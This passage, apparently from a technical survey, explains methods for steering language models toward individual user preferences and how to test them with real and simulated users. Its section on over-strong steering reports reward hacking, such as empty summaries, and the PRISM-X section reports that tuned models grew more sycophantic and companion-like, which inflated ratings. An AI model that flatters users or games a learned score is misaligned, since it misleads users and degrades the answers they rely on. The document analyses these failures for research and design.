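Some methods apply a learned preference only by adding text to the prompt or choosing among finished replies, so they work with almost any model. Others change the probabilities of words, the model's internal activations or its parameters, which requires more access to the model. All of them need a way to set how much weight the preference gets relative to the model's default behavior.

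### Describing the user in the prompt

The simplest method is to put a written profile, such as "prefers short replies without headings", before each request. This doesn't change the model, so it works even with closed models that developers can only send text to. If the user edits the profile, the next reply reflects the edit.

The model has to read the extra text every time, which adds delay when the text is long. *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also points out that pasting in a user's records each time exposes personal data to whoever runs the model. Old or irrelevant records can distract the model.

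A prompt gives only rough control over how strongly a preference affects the output. A designer can write "slightly prefers" or "strongly prefers", but has to find the effect of each phrase by trial, and that effect will differ between models. A limit such as "under 150 words" is easier to check but may be too rigid. However, prompting lets the model use the profile and the request together, so it can write a longer reply when the user asks for a full contract.

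### Picking the best of several replies

In best-of-N selection, the model writes N replies to the same request, and the system shows the user the one with the highest score. If the score contained only the user's preference for brevity, a short wrong answer would beat a slightly longer correct one. The system therefore adds the user's score to one that measures general quality:

score = default score + β × user score

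β sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the default scorer favours the longer of two replies by 0.5. The user who picked the shorter reply 9 times in 12 has a learned weight of 0.78 for short replies. With β at 0.5, steering adds 0.39 to the shorter reply's score, and the longer reply still wins. With β at 1, it adds 0.78, and the shorter reply wins by 0.28. The shorter reply wins only if β exceeds 0.5/0.78, or about 0.64.

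The system can also allow for uncertainty in the weight, whose standard deviation is 0.53. A cautious designer might use 0.25, one standard deviation below the estimate. The short reply would then need a β above 2.

The 0.64 threshold for β is meaningful only if both scores are on the same scale. Multiplying all the default scorer's scores by ten would leave its rankings unchanged, but the gap between the two replies would be 5 and β would have to exceed 6.4. One remedy is to score a common set of replies with both scorers, then subtract each scorer's average and divide by its standard deviation. Another is to fit both scorers with the logistic choice model, so that a reply scoring 1 point higher than another always has a 73% chance of being picked over it.

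Even on a common scale, the sum can count the same preference twice. The weight of 0.78 was fitted to the user's picks alone, so it already describes her whole preference about length and predicts that she picks the short reply 69% of the time. Adding the default scorer's 0.5 advantage for the longer reply lowers that prediction to 57%. The system can avoid this by including the default score when it fits the weight. The weight then measures how far the user departs from the default. If the default scorer had rated the longer reply 0.5 higher in all 12 pairs, the weight would be 1.14. With β at 1, the short reply would score 0.64 higher overall, and the prediction would be 65%.

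A larger N also strengthens the steering, because the best reply in a larger pool tends to score higher. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 8 replies is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 is 1.8 above it. But selection can't produce a reply that the model didn't write. If only 5% of the model's replies would suit the user, a pool of 8 has a 34% chance of containing one, and a pool of 64 has a 96% chance.

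Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, measured how much good selection could achieve. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write many replies and compared each with what the user had written. The match kept improving as the pool grew when they picked the reply that shared the most wording with the user's text, but it stopped improving almost immediately when they used general-purpose reward models to choose. The first result is an upper limit because the same measure was used to select the replies and to score them. Shared wording is also only a rough sign of satisfaction. Still, the comparison suggests that the pool often contains well-suited replies that general-purpose reward models miss.

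Best-of-N needs N generations and N scorings per request. The generations can run in parallel, so the user need not wait N times as long, but the total computation still grows with N. Ma and colleagues found that scoring a pool of replies with an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about as much computation as generating it. They replaced the reward model with a network of 1 to 30 million parameters, whose input is the generator's internal state at the end of the request, the user's history and each reply. On all nine datasets, the network chose better replies than the general reward models did, and its scoring time was about ten thousand times shorter. It was trained on text that users had written, so the results don't show how well it would learn from forced choices.

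### Changing word probabilities during generation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A system with access to these probabilities can raise them for tokens that lead towards replies the user would like, without first generating a whole pool of replies.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, do this while collecting the user's picks. They score each candidate token v as follows:

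score(v) = P(v) + ω × r(text so far, followed by v)

P(v) is the probability from the unmodified model. The function r is a small neural network that estimates how well a piece of text fits the user, and ω sets the strength. The method goes through these steps:

1. The user sends a request, and T-POP starts two replies.
2. For each reply, it takes the 40 most probable next tokens and combines them into one list of candidates.
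3. It extends the first reply with the highest-scoring token. This reply is the system's best guess at what the user wants.
4. It extends the second reply with the token that has the highest sum of score and an uncertainty bonus. The bonus is larger when the second reply would differ from the first in ways that earlier pairs have not tested.
5. When both replies are complete, the user picks one.
6. T-POP retrains r on all the picks so far, using the logistic choice model with a penalty on large parameters. It does this in the background, so the user can continue.

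When the system has enough picks, it stops updating r and writes only the first kind of reply.

Suppose the most probable next token has a probability of 0.5 and an r of 0.1, while another has a probability of 0.3 and an r of 0.4. With ω at 0.5, their scores are 0.55 and 0.50, so the more probable token wins. Raising ω to 1 changes the scores to 0.60 and 0.70, so the other token wins. Because P(v) is at most 1, r can outweigh it when ω is large. With ω at 5, a token with a probability of 0.01 and an r of 0.5 would beat one with a probability of 0.99 and an r of 0.2. The limit of 40 candidates excludes the least plausible tokens, and performance fell when Qu and colleagues raised it to 80.

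T-POP was tested on simulated users, each of whom wanted replies that were creative, verbose, concise or uplifting. In the concise test with Llama 3.1 8B, a separate reward model gave ordinary replies an average score of 0.39. T-POP reached 0.56 after 5 picks, 0.63 after 10 and 0.66 at the end of training. Amulet, which also adjusts token probabilities but doesn't learn from picks, scored 0.67.

Each of these users had a preference that could be described in one word, so stating it in the prompt is a strong alternative to T-POP. With GPT-4o as the judge, prompting beat ordinary replies 97.0% of the time, and T-POP beat them 97.4% of the time. The gap was larger with two other judges, at 73.4% for prompting and 98.2% for T-POP with one, and 81.4% and 90.9% with the other.

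Some of T-POP's improvement probably comes from something other than the user's picks. When Qu and colleagues reversed 37 of 100 picks, the score barely changed. With 49 reversed, which leaves almost no information about the user, it was still 0.61. With 89 reversed, it was 0.49, above the 0.45 of an untrained network. If the picks were the only source of the improvement, reversing most of them should have steered the replies away from the user's preferences.

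T-POP took 0.18 seconds per token, twice as long as Amulet, and 23 seconds per request in the researchers' set-up. Ma and colleagues' small network can guide generation with less computation, because it is used only when the model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. That method generates only one response, but it provides only part of the benefit of choosing from a full pool.

### Adding a direction to the model's activations

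As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Some qualities of the output, such as formality, correspond roughly to directions in the space of these lists. Activation steering adds such a direction, v, to the activations h at a chosen layer while the model writes:

new h = h + α × v

A larger α gives stronger steering, a negative α steers the opposite way, and an α of zero restores the default. The addition takes almost no computing time, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that offer closed models usually don't provide.

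In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) used forced choices to set the steering strength. They first made a direction for each preference, such as cheap or luxurious. GPT-4o wrote example replies for both ends of the preference, and the researchers trained a logistic regression to separate the activations that the two sets produced. They used its coefficients as the direction for that preference, which was the same for all users.

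A user then compared two replies written at different strengths, and the system moved the less preferred setting towards the other. For example, if reply A had a strength of −40 and reply B had 40, and the user slightly preferred B, A's strength would move to 0. The user repeated this two or three times, and the system used the average of the last two settings.

Fourteen people tried this and three other interfaces, using a model with 9 billion parameters. The calibrated chatbot's replies matched the preferences participants had stated beforehand fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.11 for a chatbot without steering. But the steering strength that calibration chose had almost no correlation with the preference the replies expressed (0.04). Calibration set one participant's chatbot to 75% budget, and the participant then had to keep asking for luxury gifts. The match may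 therefore be partly due to participants correcting the chatbot in words. Participants were not significantly more satisfied with any steered chatbot than with the unsteered one.

Two or three choices may be enough to set one number, but a direction is made up of many numbers and may need more choices. A system could estimate a direction by subtracting the activations of the rejected reply from those of the chosen one in each pair, then averaging the differences. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) averages a similar difference, but takes it from requests for revision. When a user says "make it shorter", for example, it subtracts the activations of the first reply from those of a later one. It then averages the results over the user's conversations, so that changes specific to one topic tend to cancel out and recurring ones remain.

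The researchers tested the method on 40 simulated users. For each user, they estimated the direction from 60 conversations and tested it on ten new topics. A language model compared the replies on each user's behalf, and the researchers converted its judgments into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. With the smaller of two models, the best setting scored 1605 and the default 1364, a gap that corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons.

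Much of the gain came from changes that most of the simulated users liked. Wang and colleagues also tested five of the users with directions taken from other users. With the smaller model, a user's own direction scored only 32 to 72 points higher than another user's, depending on the settings. If these figures are comparable with the overall gain of 241 points, at least two-thirds of that gain was not specific to the user.

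A single direction also applies the same change to every request. The assistant in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) instead keeps a separate direction and strength for each kind of preference and updates them from the user's ordinary feedback.

FleetPilot, a method by Du and colleagues, builds a new direction for each request. For every past exchange, it runs the model twice on the same question and answer, once with context relevant to the user and once with irrelevant context, and stores the difference in activations. When a new request arrives, it retrieves the differences from the most similar exchanges and combines them, so a user's habits in work emails have little influence on the recipes the model writes for her. FleetPilot learns from past exchanges instead of the user's picks, and like the other steering methods, it needs access to the model's internals.

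### Merging specialist models

Another approach starts with several specialist versions of one model, each trained to do well on a single measure, such as clarity or vivid language. Averaging their parameters produces a model that combines their strengths to some degree:

merged parameters = λ₁ × specialist 1 + λ₂ × specialist 2 + … + λ_L × specialist L

The λs are at least zero and add up to 1. The specialists are the same for everyone, so the system needs only a new set of λs for each user.

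In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer the λs from forced choices using a method they call Bayesian Pairwise Merging. It scores both outputs in a pair on all L measures, puts the measures on one scale, and divides each difference between the outputs by the largest absolute difference. A pair that differs by 2 and 1 on two measures is therefore treated the same as a pair that differs by 0.2 and 0.1, so a near-tie counts as much as a clear contrast.

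The logistic choice model connects these differences, d, to the user's picks:

P(A over B) = logistic(w · d / τ)

Here τ reflects how noisy the user's choices are. The prior treats all measures alike. After each set of picks, the method computes the posterior over the weights w and uses its mean as the λs. A user who has made no picks gets an equal mixture of all the specialists, and the mixture shifts as picks accumulate. A designer who wanted weaker steering could blend the result with the equal mixture.

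The researchers tested the method on radiology report summaries (29 specialists), image captions (21) and short stories (16). Language models played the users and judged the results. The table shows how often Bayesian Pairwise Merging beat each alternative after 100 picks, excluding ties.

| Alternative | Radiology summaries | Image captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture of specialists | 91.7% | 77.1% | 64.3% |
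| Best of eight replies from the equal mixture | 82.5% | 67.6% | 56.8% |
| Equal mixture with written principles in the prompt | 74.4% | 48.2% | 44.0% |
| Merging with weights fitted without a prior | 28.4% | 44.7% | 43.4% |
| Separate fine-tuning for each user | 37.9% | 7.9% | 36.1% |

Merging beat best-of-N on all three tasks. Written principles, which a language model inferred from the same picks, did slightly better than merging on captions and stories. Fine-tuning a model for each user beat merging on all three tasks, most clearly on captions, but it requires a training run per person. With 500 picks, merging won 57.6% of comparisons with fine-tuning on summaries and 49.0% on stories, but still only 16.0% on captions.

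The prior made the merging weights more stable across samples of picks, but it also made the outputs less popular. It pulls every user's weights towards the equal mixture, which was a poor starting point for these simulated users.

Shen and colleagues also used simulations to check whether the posterior's 90% intervals were well calibrated. The intervals contained the true value of w/τ 88.9% of the time after 10 picks and 89.2% after 25, close to the intended 90%. Intervals based on the prior alone had similar coverage and width, so these few picks had hardly reduced the uncertainty. The simulated users followed the method's own model and prior, so coverage could be worse for real people.

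Accurate preference weights don't guarantee the right mixture. If a user gives clarity 60% of the weight, a merged model with a 60% share from the clarity specialist may not strike the balance she wants. Merging requires the parameters of every specialist, but after that, each reply takes about as much computation as one from an ordinary model.

### Training user tokens with the model

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes P-DPO, which trains the model and its representation of each user together. P-DPO gives each user a few learned tokens, which are lists of numbers in the same format the model uses for words, and places them before the request. The tokens don't correspond to readable text. Training adjusts them so that they lead the model to write what that user prefers.

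The method builds on direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. P-DPO minimises

loss = −average of [α × ln logistic(m_user) + (1 − α) × ln logistic(m_generic)]

where

m = β × [ln(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]

- π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The first logarithm is positive if training has made the chosen reply more likely, and the second is negative if it has made the rejected reply less likely.
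- m is therefore large when training has moved the model towards the chosen reply and away from the rejected one. It takes the place of the score difference in the logistic choice model.
- β controls how far the model moves from the original. It is not the steering strength from the earlier example, and it works in the opposite direction. If the chosen reply has become twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the bracket equals 1.39. With β at 1, the predicted chance of the user's pick is 80%. With β at 0.1, it is only 53%, so the model has to move further to fit the same pick.
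- m_user uses the tokens of the person who made the pick, while m_generic uses one set of tokens shared by everyone.
- α divides the training between them. At 1, only the personal tokens count. At 0, the method becomes ordinary pooled tuning. Li and colleagues used 0.5 in their main tests.

A new user gets only the shared tokens, so the replies she receives reflect common preferences until the developer trains tokens for her. In one version, each person's tokens are a weighted mixture of a few shared sets, much like PAL's prototypes.

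In a test with six simulated users, Li and colleagues compared P-DPO with a model that had each user's preference written in its prompt. GPT-4 picked P-DPO's replies 70% of the time, although P-DPO had learned only from choices between pairs of replies. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants likewise rated both fine-tuned models above prompting.

The user tokens add little computation to each request. Training is more demanding because it requires full access to the model and enough choices from each person. P-DPO also has no simple way to adjust the strength of personalization after training, although a developer could try blending a user's tokens with the shared ones.

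### When steering is too strong

In another of Li and colleagues' tests, a model took a learned preference to an extreme. They trained the model with P-DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using seven simulated users who always picked the longer summary and three who always picked the shorter one. For those three, the trained model produced empty summaries. The training data contained no empty summaries, but the three users' choices fit the rule that shorter is always better, and an empty summary is the shortest possible.

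Li and colleagues treat this as the correct result because it best satisfies the preference they simulated. A real user who always picks the shorter summary still wants a summary. She only compared summaries of ordinary length, so her picks provide no evidence about extremely short ones. If her ideal is 150 words and every summary she saw was longer, cutting one below 150 words still raises the learned score but makes her less satisfied.

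Random errors in the score are less harmful. If half of the variation in scores is error, and both quality and error follow a bell curve, a reply that scores 2 points higher is on average 1 point better. Stronger selection then still improves the replies, but by less than their scores rise. Satisfaction falls when the highest-scoring outputs are bad in a way the score doesn't measure, as with the empty summaries.

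*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the hacking threshold as the point at which further optimisation starts to reduce the true reward. It proves that, under mild conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point, including for best-of-N as N grows. A designer can therefore increase the strength of optimisation in steps and stop when users no longer prefer the result, without missing a second, higher peak.

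T-POP's results followed this pattern. Its replies improved sharply when ω rose from 0 to 0.1, were best at about 1, and got worse at 2 and 5. Qu and colleagues attribute the decline to the learned reward overriding the model's tendency to produce coherent text. Bo and colleagues found that activation steering also damaged replies outside a certain range of strengths, which differed between models. In UPSHIFT's benchmark tests, an α of 0.05 gave 76.4% accuracy and 0.07 gave 76.1%, but with 1,000 examples a difference that small could be chance.

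Steering meant to change style can also change content. A direction in activation space includes everything that tended to differ between the two sets of replies. If the simpler replies also contained fewer warnings, steering towards simplicity may remove warnings from an answer about medication. A system can catch this by generating each test reply with and without steering and checking whether the facts, warnings and conclusions match. It can also have the default model write an answer first, and use the stored preference only to rewrite it.

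Steering increases the learned score, so the score can't be used to detect any of these problems. The steering strength, β, has to be set with separate evidence. For example, the system could show the user replies written at β values of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, to requests it didn't use to estimate her preferences, and keep the value whose replies she picks most often.

### Comparing the methods

The numbers of choices in the table come mostly from simulated users, so real people may need more.

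| Method | Choices needed | Cost per request | Access to the model | Can the user inspect the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written profile in the prompt | About 5 or more | Extra text to read | Text only | Yes, the profile is readable |
| Best-of-N | About 10 with dimensions learned from other users, and dozens without | N replies, plus scoring | Text only, if a separate model scores the replies | Yes, if the weights are for named features |
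| Changing word probabilities (T-POP) | 5 to 20 | About twice the time per token of a similar method | Probabilities of the next token | No, the preference is inside a neural network |
| Activation steering | 2 or 3 to set the strength of an existing direction, and many more examples to learn a new one | Almost none | Internal activations | The strength, but not a learned direction |
| Merging specialists | Some benefit from 10, with most tests at 100 or 500 | Almost none after merging | Parameters of all the specialists | Yes, as weights on named measures |
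| Learned user tokens (P-DPO) | Enough to train each user's tokens; no minimum established | A few extra tokens | Full access for training | No, the tokens are not readable |

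## Testing the result with real users

Steering can raise the learned score while the user likes the replies less, and many of the success rates for steering methods come from simulated users. To know whether a method works, a designer has to check with real users whether the stored preference predicts their later picks and whether they prefer the steered replies.

### The test procedure

The prediction test should split the record by date, so that the system learns the preference from a user's earlier picks and then predicts the later ones. If the designer holds back random picks instead, many will come from the same sessions as the picks the system learned from. Picks from the same session will share the user's topic and mood that day, so the test will overstate how well the system predicts future picks.

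Interpreting the personal estimate's accuracy requires both the pooled model's accuracy on the same picks and the maximum accuracy possible given the user's inconsistency. Repeating some pairs gives an estimate of that maximum. If the pooled model predicts 62% of the later picks, the personal estimate predicts 65%, and the maximum is about 75%, the personal estimate has achieved 3 of the 13 points of possible improvement, or about 23%. Using 100% as the maximum would understate this as 3 of 38 points, or about 8%.

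A preference that predicts picks between existing replies may still produce bad new ones. The designer should therefore have users compare replies to new requests without knowing which model wrote which. Three comparisons are useful:

- Steered replies against the default show the total effect.
- Steered replies against pooled tuning show what information about the individual adds.
- Steered replies against replies steered for a different user show whether the gain depends on this user's preferences or on changes most people would like.

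The test requests should come from the user's own work, because that is what people judge models on. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, about "vibe-testing", or informally trying out a model on one's own tasks. Of these, 82% had done it, and 86% had used a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The researchers then rewrote coding problems to suit four types of user and had language models judge the answers from each type's point of view. The preferred model changed in several comparisons, while neutral rewrites of the same problems mostly did not change it. No real users judged those answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

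One person can't supply enough comparisons to detect a small gain. With 20 comparisons, the margin of error on a user's win rate is about 22 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 385 comparisons, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 9,600. Designers therefore have to combine comparisons from many users. They need somewhat more comparisons than these figures because one person's answers resemble each other.

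### PRISM and PRISM-X

Much of the evidence on real people's preferences comes from PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries filled in a survey about themselves and wrote a few sentences on how they wanted a chatbot to behave. They then held conversations with 21 models. For each opening message, a participant rated up to four replies on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued with the model they had rated highest. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, each linked to the person who gave it. Researchers who need forced choices convert the ratings to pairs and treat the higher-rated reply as the one chosen.

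*PRISM-X* tested whether models trained on this data suit the people who supplied it. In September 2025, nearly two years later, the researchers brought back 530 of the participants, who came from 52 countries. Each of them talked to four models:

- the default, which was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters
- the same model after pooled tuning on the PRISM preferences
- the same model after personal tuning by P-DPO, which learns a few tokens for each user
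- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

For the prompted model, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The description contained either demographic details alone or those details plus the participant's own statement and GPT-4o's summary of their past choices.

Each participant went through four rounds on different subjects: anything they liked, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. PRISM had not covered the last of these. In each round the participant wrote an opening message, saw a reply from each of the four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription. The models had anonymous labels and random positions on the screen.

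| Model | First choice after one reply | Rating compared with the default | Rating difference after allowing for length | Weekly price compared with the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +3.3 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +2.5 | +$0.33 |
| Default | 22.0% | – | – | – |
| Prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 | −2.0 | −$0.22 |

Pooled tuning accounts for 6.5 of the 9.8 points by which personal tuning beat the default as a first choice, and for about three-quarters of the difference in ratings. Personal tuning's extra 1.5 rating points over pooled tuning were statistically significant, but its lead in first choices was borderline. Based on the rankings after the full conversations, a participant would place personal tuning above pooled tuning an estimated 51% of the time, with a 95% interval from 49% to 53%.

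A minority of users could still benefit even though the average was only 51%. The average would be the same if one user in ten preferred the personal model 60% of the time and everyone else was indifferent. The experiment also didn't test participants with models tuned to someone else, so it can't confirm that the small extra gain came from each person's own preferences.

About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message in place of a reply, and the pooled model failed more often than the others. An error on the first turn lowered a conversation's rating by about 56 points. The rating differences in the table are adjusted for these errors. Without the adjustment, personal tuning would have appeared to lead pooled tuning by 4.0 points instead of 1.5.

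The old preferences still seem to have been useful after two years. When shown the statement they had written in 2023, 92% of participants agreed that it still represented them, although 47% edited it when invited to, mostly lightly. Over the same period, the share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. The 92% is probably too high, because choice-blindness experiments found that people tend to accept a record of their own choices even when it is wrong. But the tuned models still won using the old preferences, which is better evidence that the preferences had lasted.

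### Length and flattery

The researchers told every model to answer in about 50 words, but some followed the instruction more closely than others. First replies from the two tuned models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 from the default model and 262 from the prompted one, or roughly 59, 51 and 44 words at six characters a word. Participants liked longer replies, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of a first choice by 1.57.

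Reply length explains much of the result. The tuned models' extra 49 characters would by themselves multiply the odds of a first choice by 1.57 to the power of 0.49, or 1.25. The actual odds ratios against the default were 1.31 for pooled tuning and 1.46 for personal tuning. When the researchers adjusted for length, these fell to 1.02 and 1.14. The ratio for prompting rose from 0.80 to 0.98, so its disadvantage in first choices came almost entirely from its shorter replies. On the final ratings, prompting remained 2 points behind the default.

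Adjusting for length may also remove some real preferences. In a reply of about 50 words, an extra sentence can add a useful fact, and a user may prefer the longer reply for that reason. Statistics can't separate the value of the content from a liking for length itself. Comparing replies that a model has written to the same length would separate them better.

Tuning also changed the tone of the replies. GPT-5.4 graded each conversation on several traits from 1 to 10. The tuned models scored 0.50 higher than the other two on sycophancy (excessive agreement and unearned flattery), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (presenting themselves as companions instead of tools), and 0.46 higher on specificity (the amount of concrete and relevant detail).

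At equal length, ratings were 4.9 points higher for each additional point of specificity, 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these by the change in each trait gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity and 1.8 for the other two together. This calculation is rough, because other factors that vary with these traits may also have affected the ratings, but it suggests that sycophancy and relationship-seeking together contributed nearly as much to the tuned models' popularity as specificity did.

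A blind comparison counts all of this as success because it records what a user likes after a few minutes, which is too soon for any harm from constant agreement to show. A test should therefore measure these traits separately, and a designer should be suspicious of a steered model that wins while becoming more flattering. Counting messages or clicks can't replace asking users which model they prefer. In *PRISM-X*, these behavioural measures identified the same best model as participants' stated preferences in only 30% to 39% of cases.

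### What may not carry over to stronger models

The default model was small by current standards, and the finding about prompting is the least likely to hold for larger ones. A stronger model should follow a written profile more reliably, and the researchers, who did not try to optimise their prompts, expect prompting to work better with frontier models. Half of the prompted participants' profiles also contained only demographic details, which are a poor guide to taste. Conversations with models given those profiles had an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for models given the full description and 65 for personally tuned models. However, size alone did not improve prompting, since participants chose the prompted model with 70 billion parameters less often on the first reply than the one with 8 billion.

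The gain from pooled tuning may also be smaller for companies' main models, because these get far more preference training than PRISM could supply.

Personal tuning added only a small gain, which could be larger or smaller in other conditions. The 50-word limit left little room for differences in structure and depth, on which users may disagree most, and each person had supplied only a handful of conversations. Longer replies and longer records might therefore favour personal tuning. The conversation topics may also have helped the pooled model. Participants returned to all three kinds of conversation they had held in 2023, and the researchers suggest that a model can learn from the question itself what kind of reply the people who ask it prefer.

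### Simulated users against real ones

The same researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant, based on the person's demographic details, description of their values and statement about how a chatbot should behave. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the real participant's four conversations. In the other, it ranked them after holding its own conversations on the same subject.

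| | Simulated, reading the real conversations | Simulated, holding its own conversations | The participant's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the participant's top-ranked model | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |
| Agreement with the full ranking (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

The last column shows how closely each person's ranking matches the ratings they gave in the same round. This agreement is probably higher than test–retest agreement would be, because test–retest compares answers from two different occasions.

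The models' overall popularity with simulated users had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with their popularity among real ones. A simulation can get this average right without any information about individuals. In a fit to the real rankings, personal tuning had a 31% chance of coming first, pooled tuning 30%, the default 22% and prompting 17%. A program that picked favourites at random with these probabilities would reproduce the overall order but match only 26% of people's actual favourites. Always picking personal tuning would match 31%, almost as many as the simulation that held its own conversations.

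Averages can also be wrong when the difference is small. The simulation given the real conversations ranked pooled tuning above personal tuning, the opposite of the human result. A developer who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that personalisation adds nothing.

Position bias causes some of the errors. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model it saw first as the best in 45% of rounds and the one it saw last in 7%. For real participants, the figure ranged only from 23% to 29% across the four positions. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring one model, but the bias still hides much of the individual's preference.

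The simulated users also favoured safe topics such as remote work and universal basic income, while real people raised abortion, immigration and recent news. Real users' messages averaged 7.3 on a 10-point scale of naturalness, and simulated users' messages averaged 2.3. The models responded to these differences by giving simulated users more flattering, specific and opinionated answers. In conversations with real people, flattery from one side tended to increase flattery from the other, but when a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less so. A developer who tested only on simulated users could therefore miss a harmful escalation of flattery.

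GPT-4o is an older model and the prompts were simple, so newer simulators may do better. Any test of this would have to check whether they match individual choices, because a high correlation between averages is easy to get. Until then, there are three kinds of evidence for the methods in earlier sections.

| Evidence | Methods |
|---|---|
| Simulated users alone | FaST, P-TTT, CoPL, T-POP, UPSHIFT, Bayesian Pairwise Merging, PAHF, PREFER |
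| Predicting real people's recorded choices | SynthesizeMe, VPL, PAL, LoRe, Meta Reward Modeling, variational reward factorisation |
| Real people judging new outputs | PReF (28 people), FSPO (50), calibrated activation steering (14), UserAlign (960), P-DPO (530) |

CODuel belongs almost entirely in the top row, since its only human check was two researchers judging on behalf of simulated students. The same method can perform very differently between rows. PAL, for example, did far better than a pooled model on simulated users but no better on real choices. Of the methods in the bottom row, only P-DPO has been compared with pooled tuning in a test with real users.

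Simulation is still useful for development, where real users would be too slow and expensive. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* sensibly began with simulation, training a proactive assistant (one that offers help unprompted) on the simulated weekly routines of 1,000 personas, and then tested it with 34 people. The participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's replies, and their satisfaction and trust rose over several sessions. Growing familiarity with the assistant could explain part of that rise, and 34 people are too few to measure a small effect, but a study of this size can show that a method works only on simulated users.

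### Personalized RewardBench

A benchmark takes fewer resources than testing with either kind of user, because it reuses one fixed set of pairs. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds its pairs from 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Every question comes with about five criteria describing what that user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a "chosen" reply that met the criteria and a "rejected" reply that avoided them. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen reply higher.

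The chosen and rejected replies were meant to differ only in how well they suited the user. Human annotators gave the chosen replies an average of at least 4.8 out of 5 for meeting the criteria, and the rejected ones less than 1.5. But the rejected replies were also a little worse in general, averaging 4.3 to 4.6 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones.

Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate reward model, getting 72% to 76% of pairs right depending on the subject, though it may have had an advantage because it had written the replies. GPT-5.1 scored 65% to 71%, and most specialised reward models scored between 60% and 72%. When given the user's criteria, Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% to 99%, so the criteria are enough to identify the better reply in almost every pair.

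These figures measure personalisation less well than the benchmark's name implies. In the main test, the reward models received the question and the replies but no information about the user, so their accuracy measures how far one user's wishes overlap with what people generally want, along with any difference in quality or style. Simple classifiers that used only features such as common function words and sentence length reached 61% to 65% accuracy after training on similar pairs. Ma and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that style is not enough to solve the benchmark, but many of the reward models did not score much higher.

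Adding the user's past questions to the input made general reward models less accurate. They did better when another model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria, and were then often more accurate than with no history at all. This supports using an intermediate description, though most of the gap to 98% remained.

The benchmark doesn't show how well reward models predict individual choices, because no user chose between these replies. A model wrote them to satisfy or violate a list, so they differ much more clearly than two ordinary replies do. On PRISM's real choices, even models given some of a new user's other choices were only about 62% to 65% accurate.

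Ma and colleagues also checked whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is for steering. They had six reward models choose the best of 16 replies from a small language model, and also used each one to train that language model. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the results was 0.26 for choosing and 0.37 for training. Both correlations were higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six models, a correlation well below 0.9 could plausibly be due to chance. The reward model with the lowest accuracy produced the second-best results in both tests. A good benchmark score is therefore only a reason to try a reward model with users.

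### Whether users accept the method

People may like the replies and still object to how a system learned to write them. At the end of *PRISM-X*, participants rated six sources of information for personalisation on usefulness, comfort and how much control they would keep. The table gives the average of the three ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source of information | Acceptability |
|---|---|
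| Instructions the user has written | 76 |
| The user's ratings or rankings of replies | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic details | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics, such as mood or personality | 50 |
| Physical reactions, such as facial expressions, recorded by camera | 36 |

The researchers call the top two methods active, because the user supplies the information on purpose, and the other four passive. The active methods averaged 74 and the passive ones 53. Participants gave chat history 71 for usefulness, close to the active methods, but only 58 for control.

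Forced choices count as active, so these answers favour them over inference from a user's conversations. But the participants had just spent most of an hour ranking replies and had agreed to take part in such a study twice, so they may be more comfortable with the method than other people. They were also judging a system that learns from answers they knowingly gave. The rating of 73 may not apply if a company records users' picks between two chat replies without making clear that the picks will shape a personal profile.

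## When a stored preference should override the model's default

Even an accurate stored preference can make a particular answer worse. Researchers call it over-personalisation when a system applies a preference where it doesn't belong or where it harms the answer. To avoid this, the system has to decide for each request whether to follow the preference or the default, and that decision depends largely on what the default protects.

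### Four kinds of default

Some defaults are matters of taste, such as length, tone and format. Others are matters of judgement, such as which points to include and whether to disagree with the user. Some keep the answer true, and some keep the user and other people safe.

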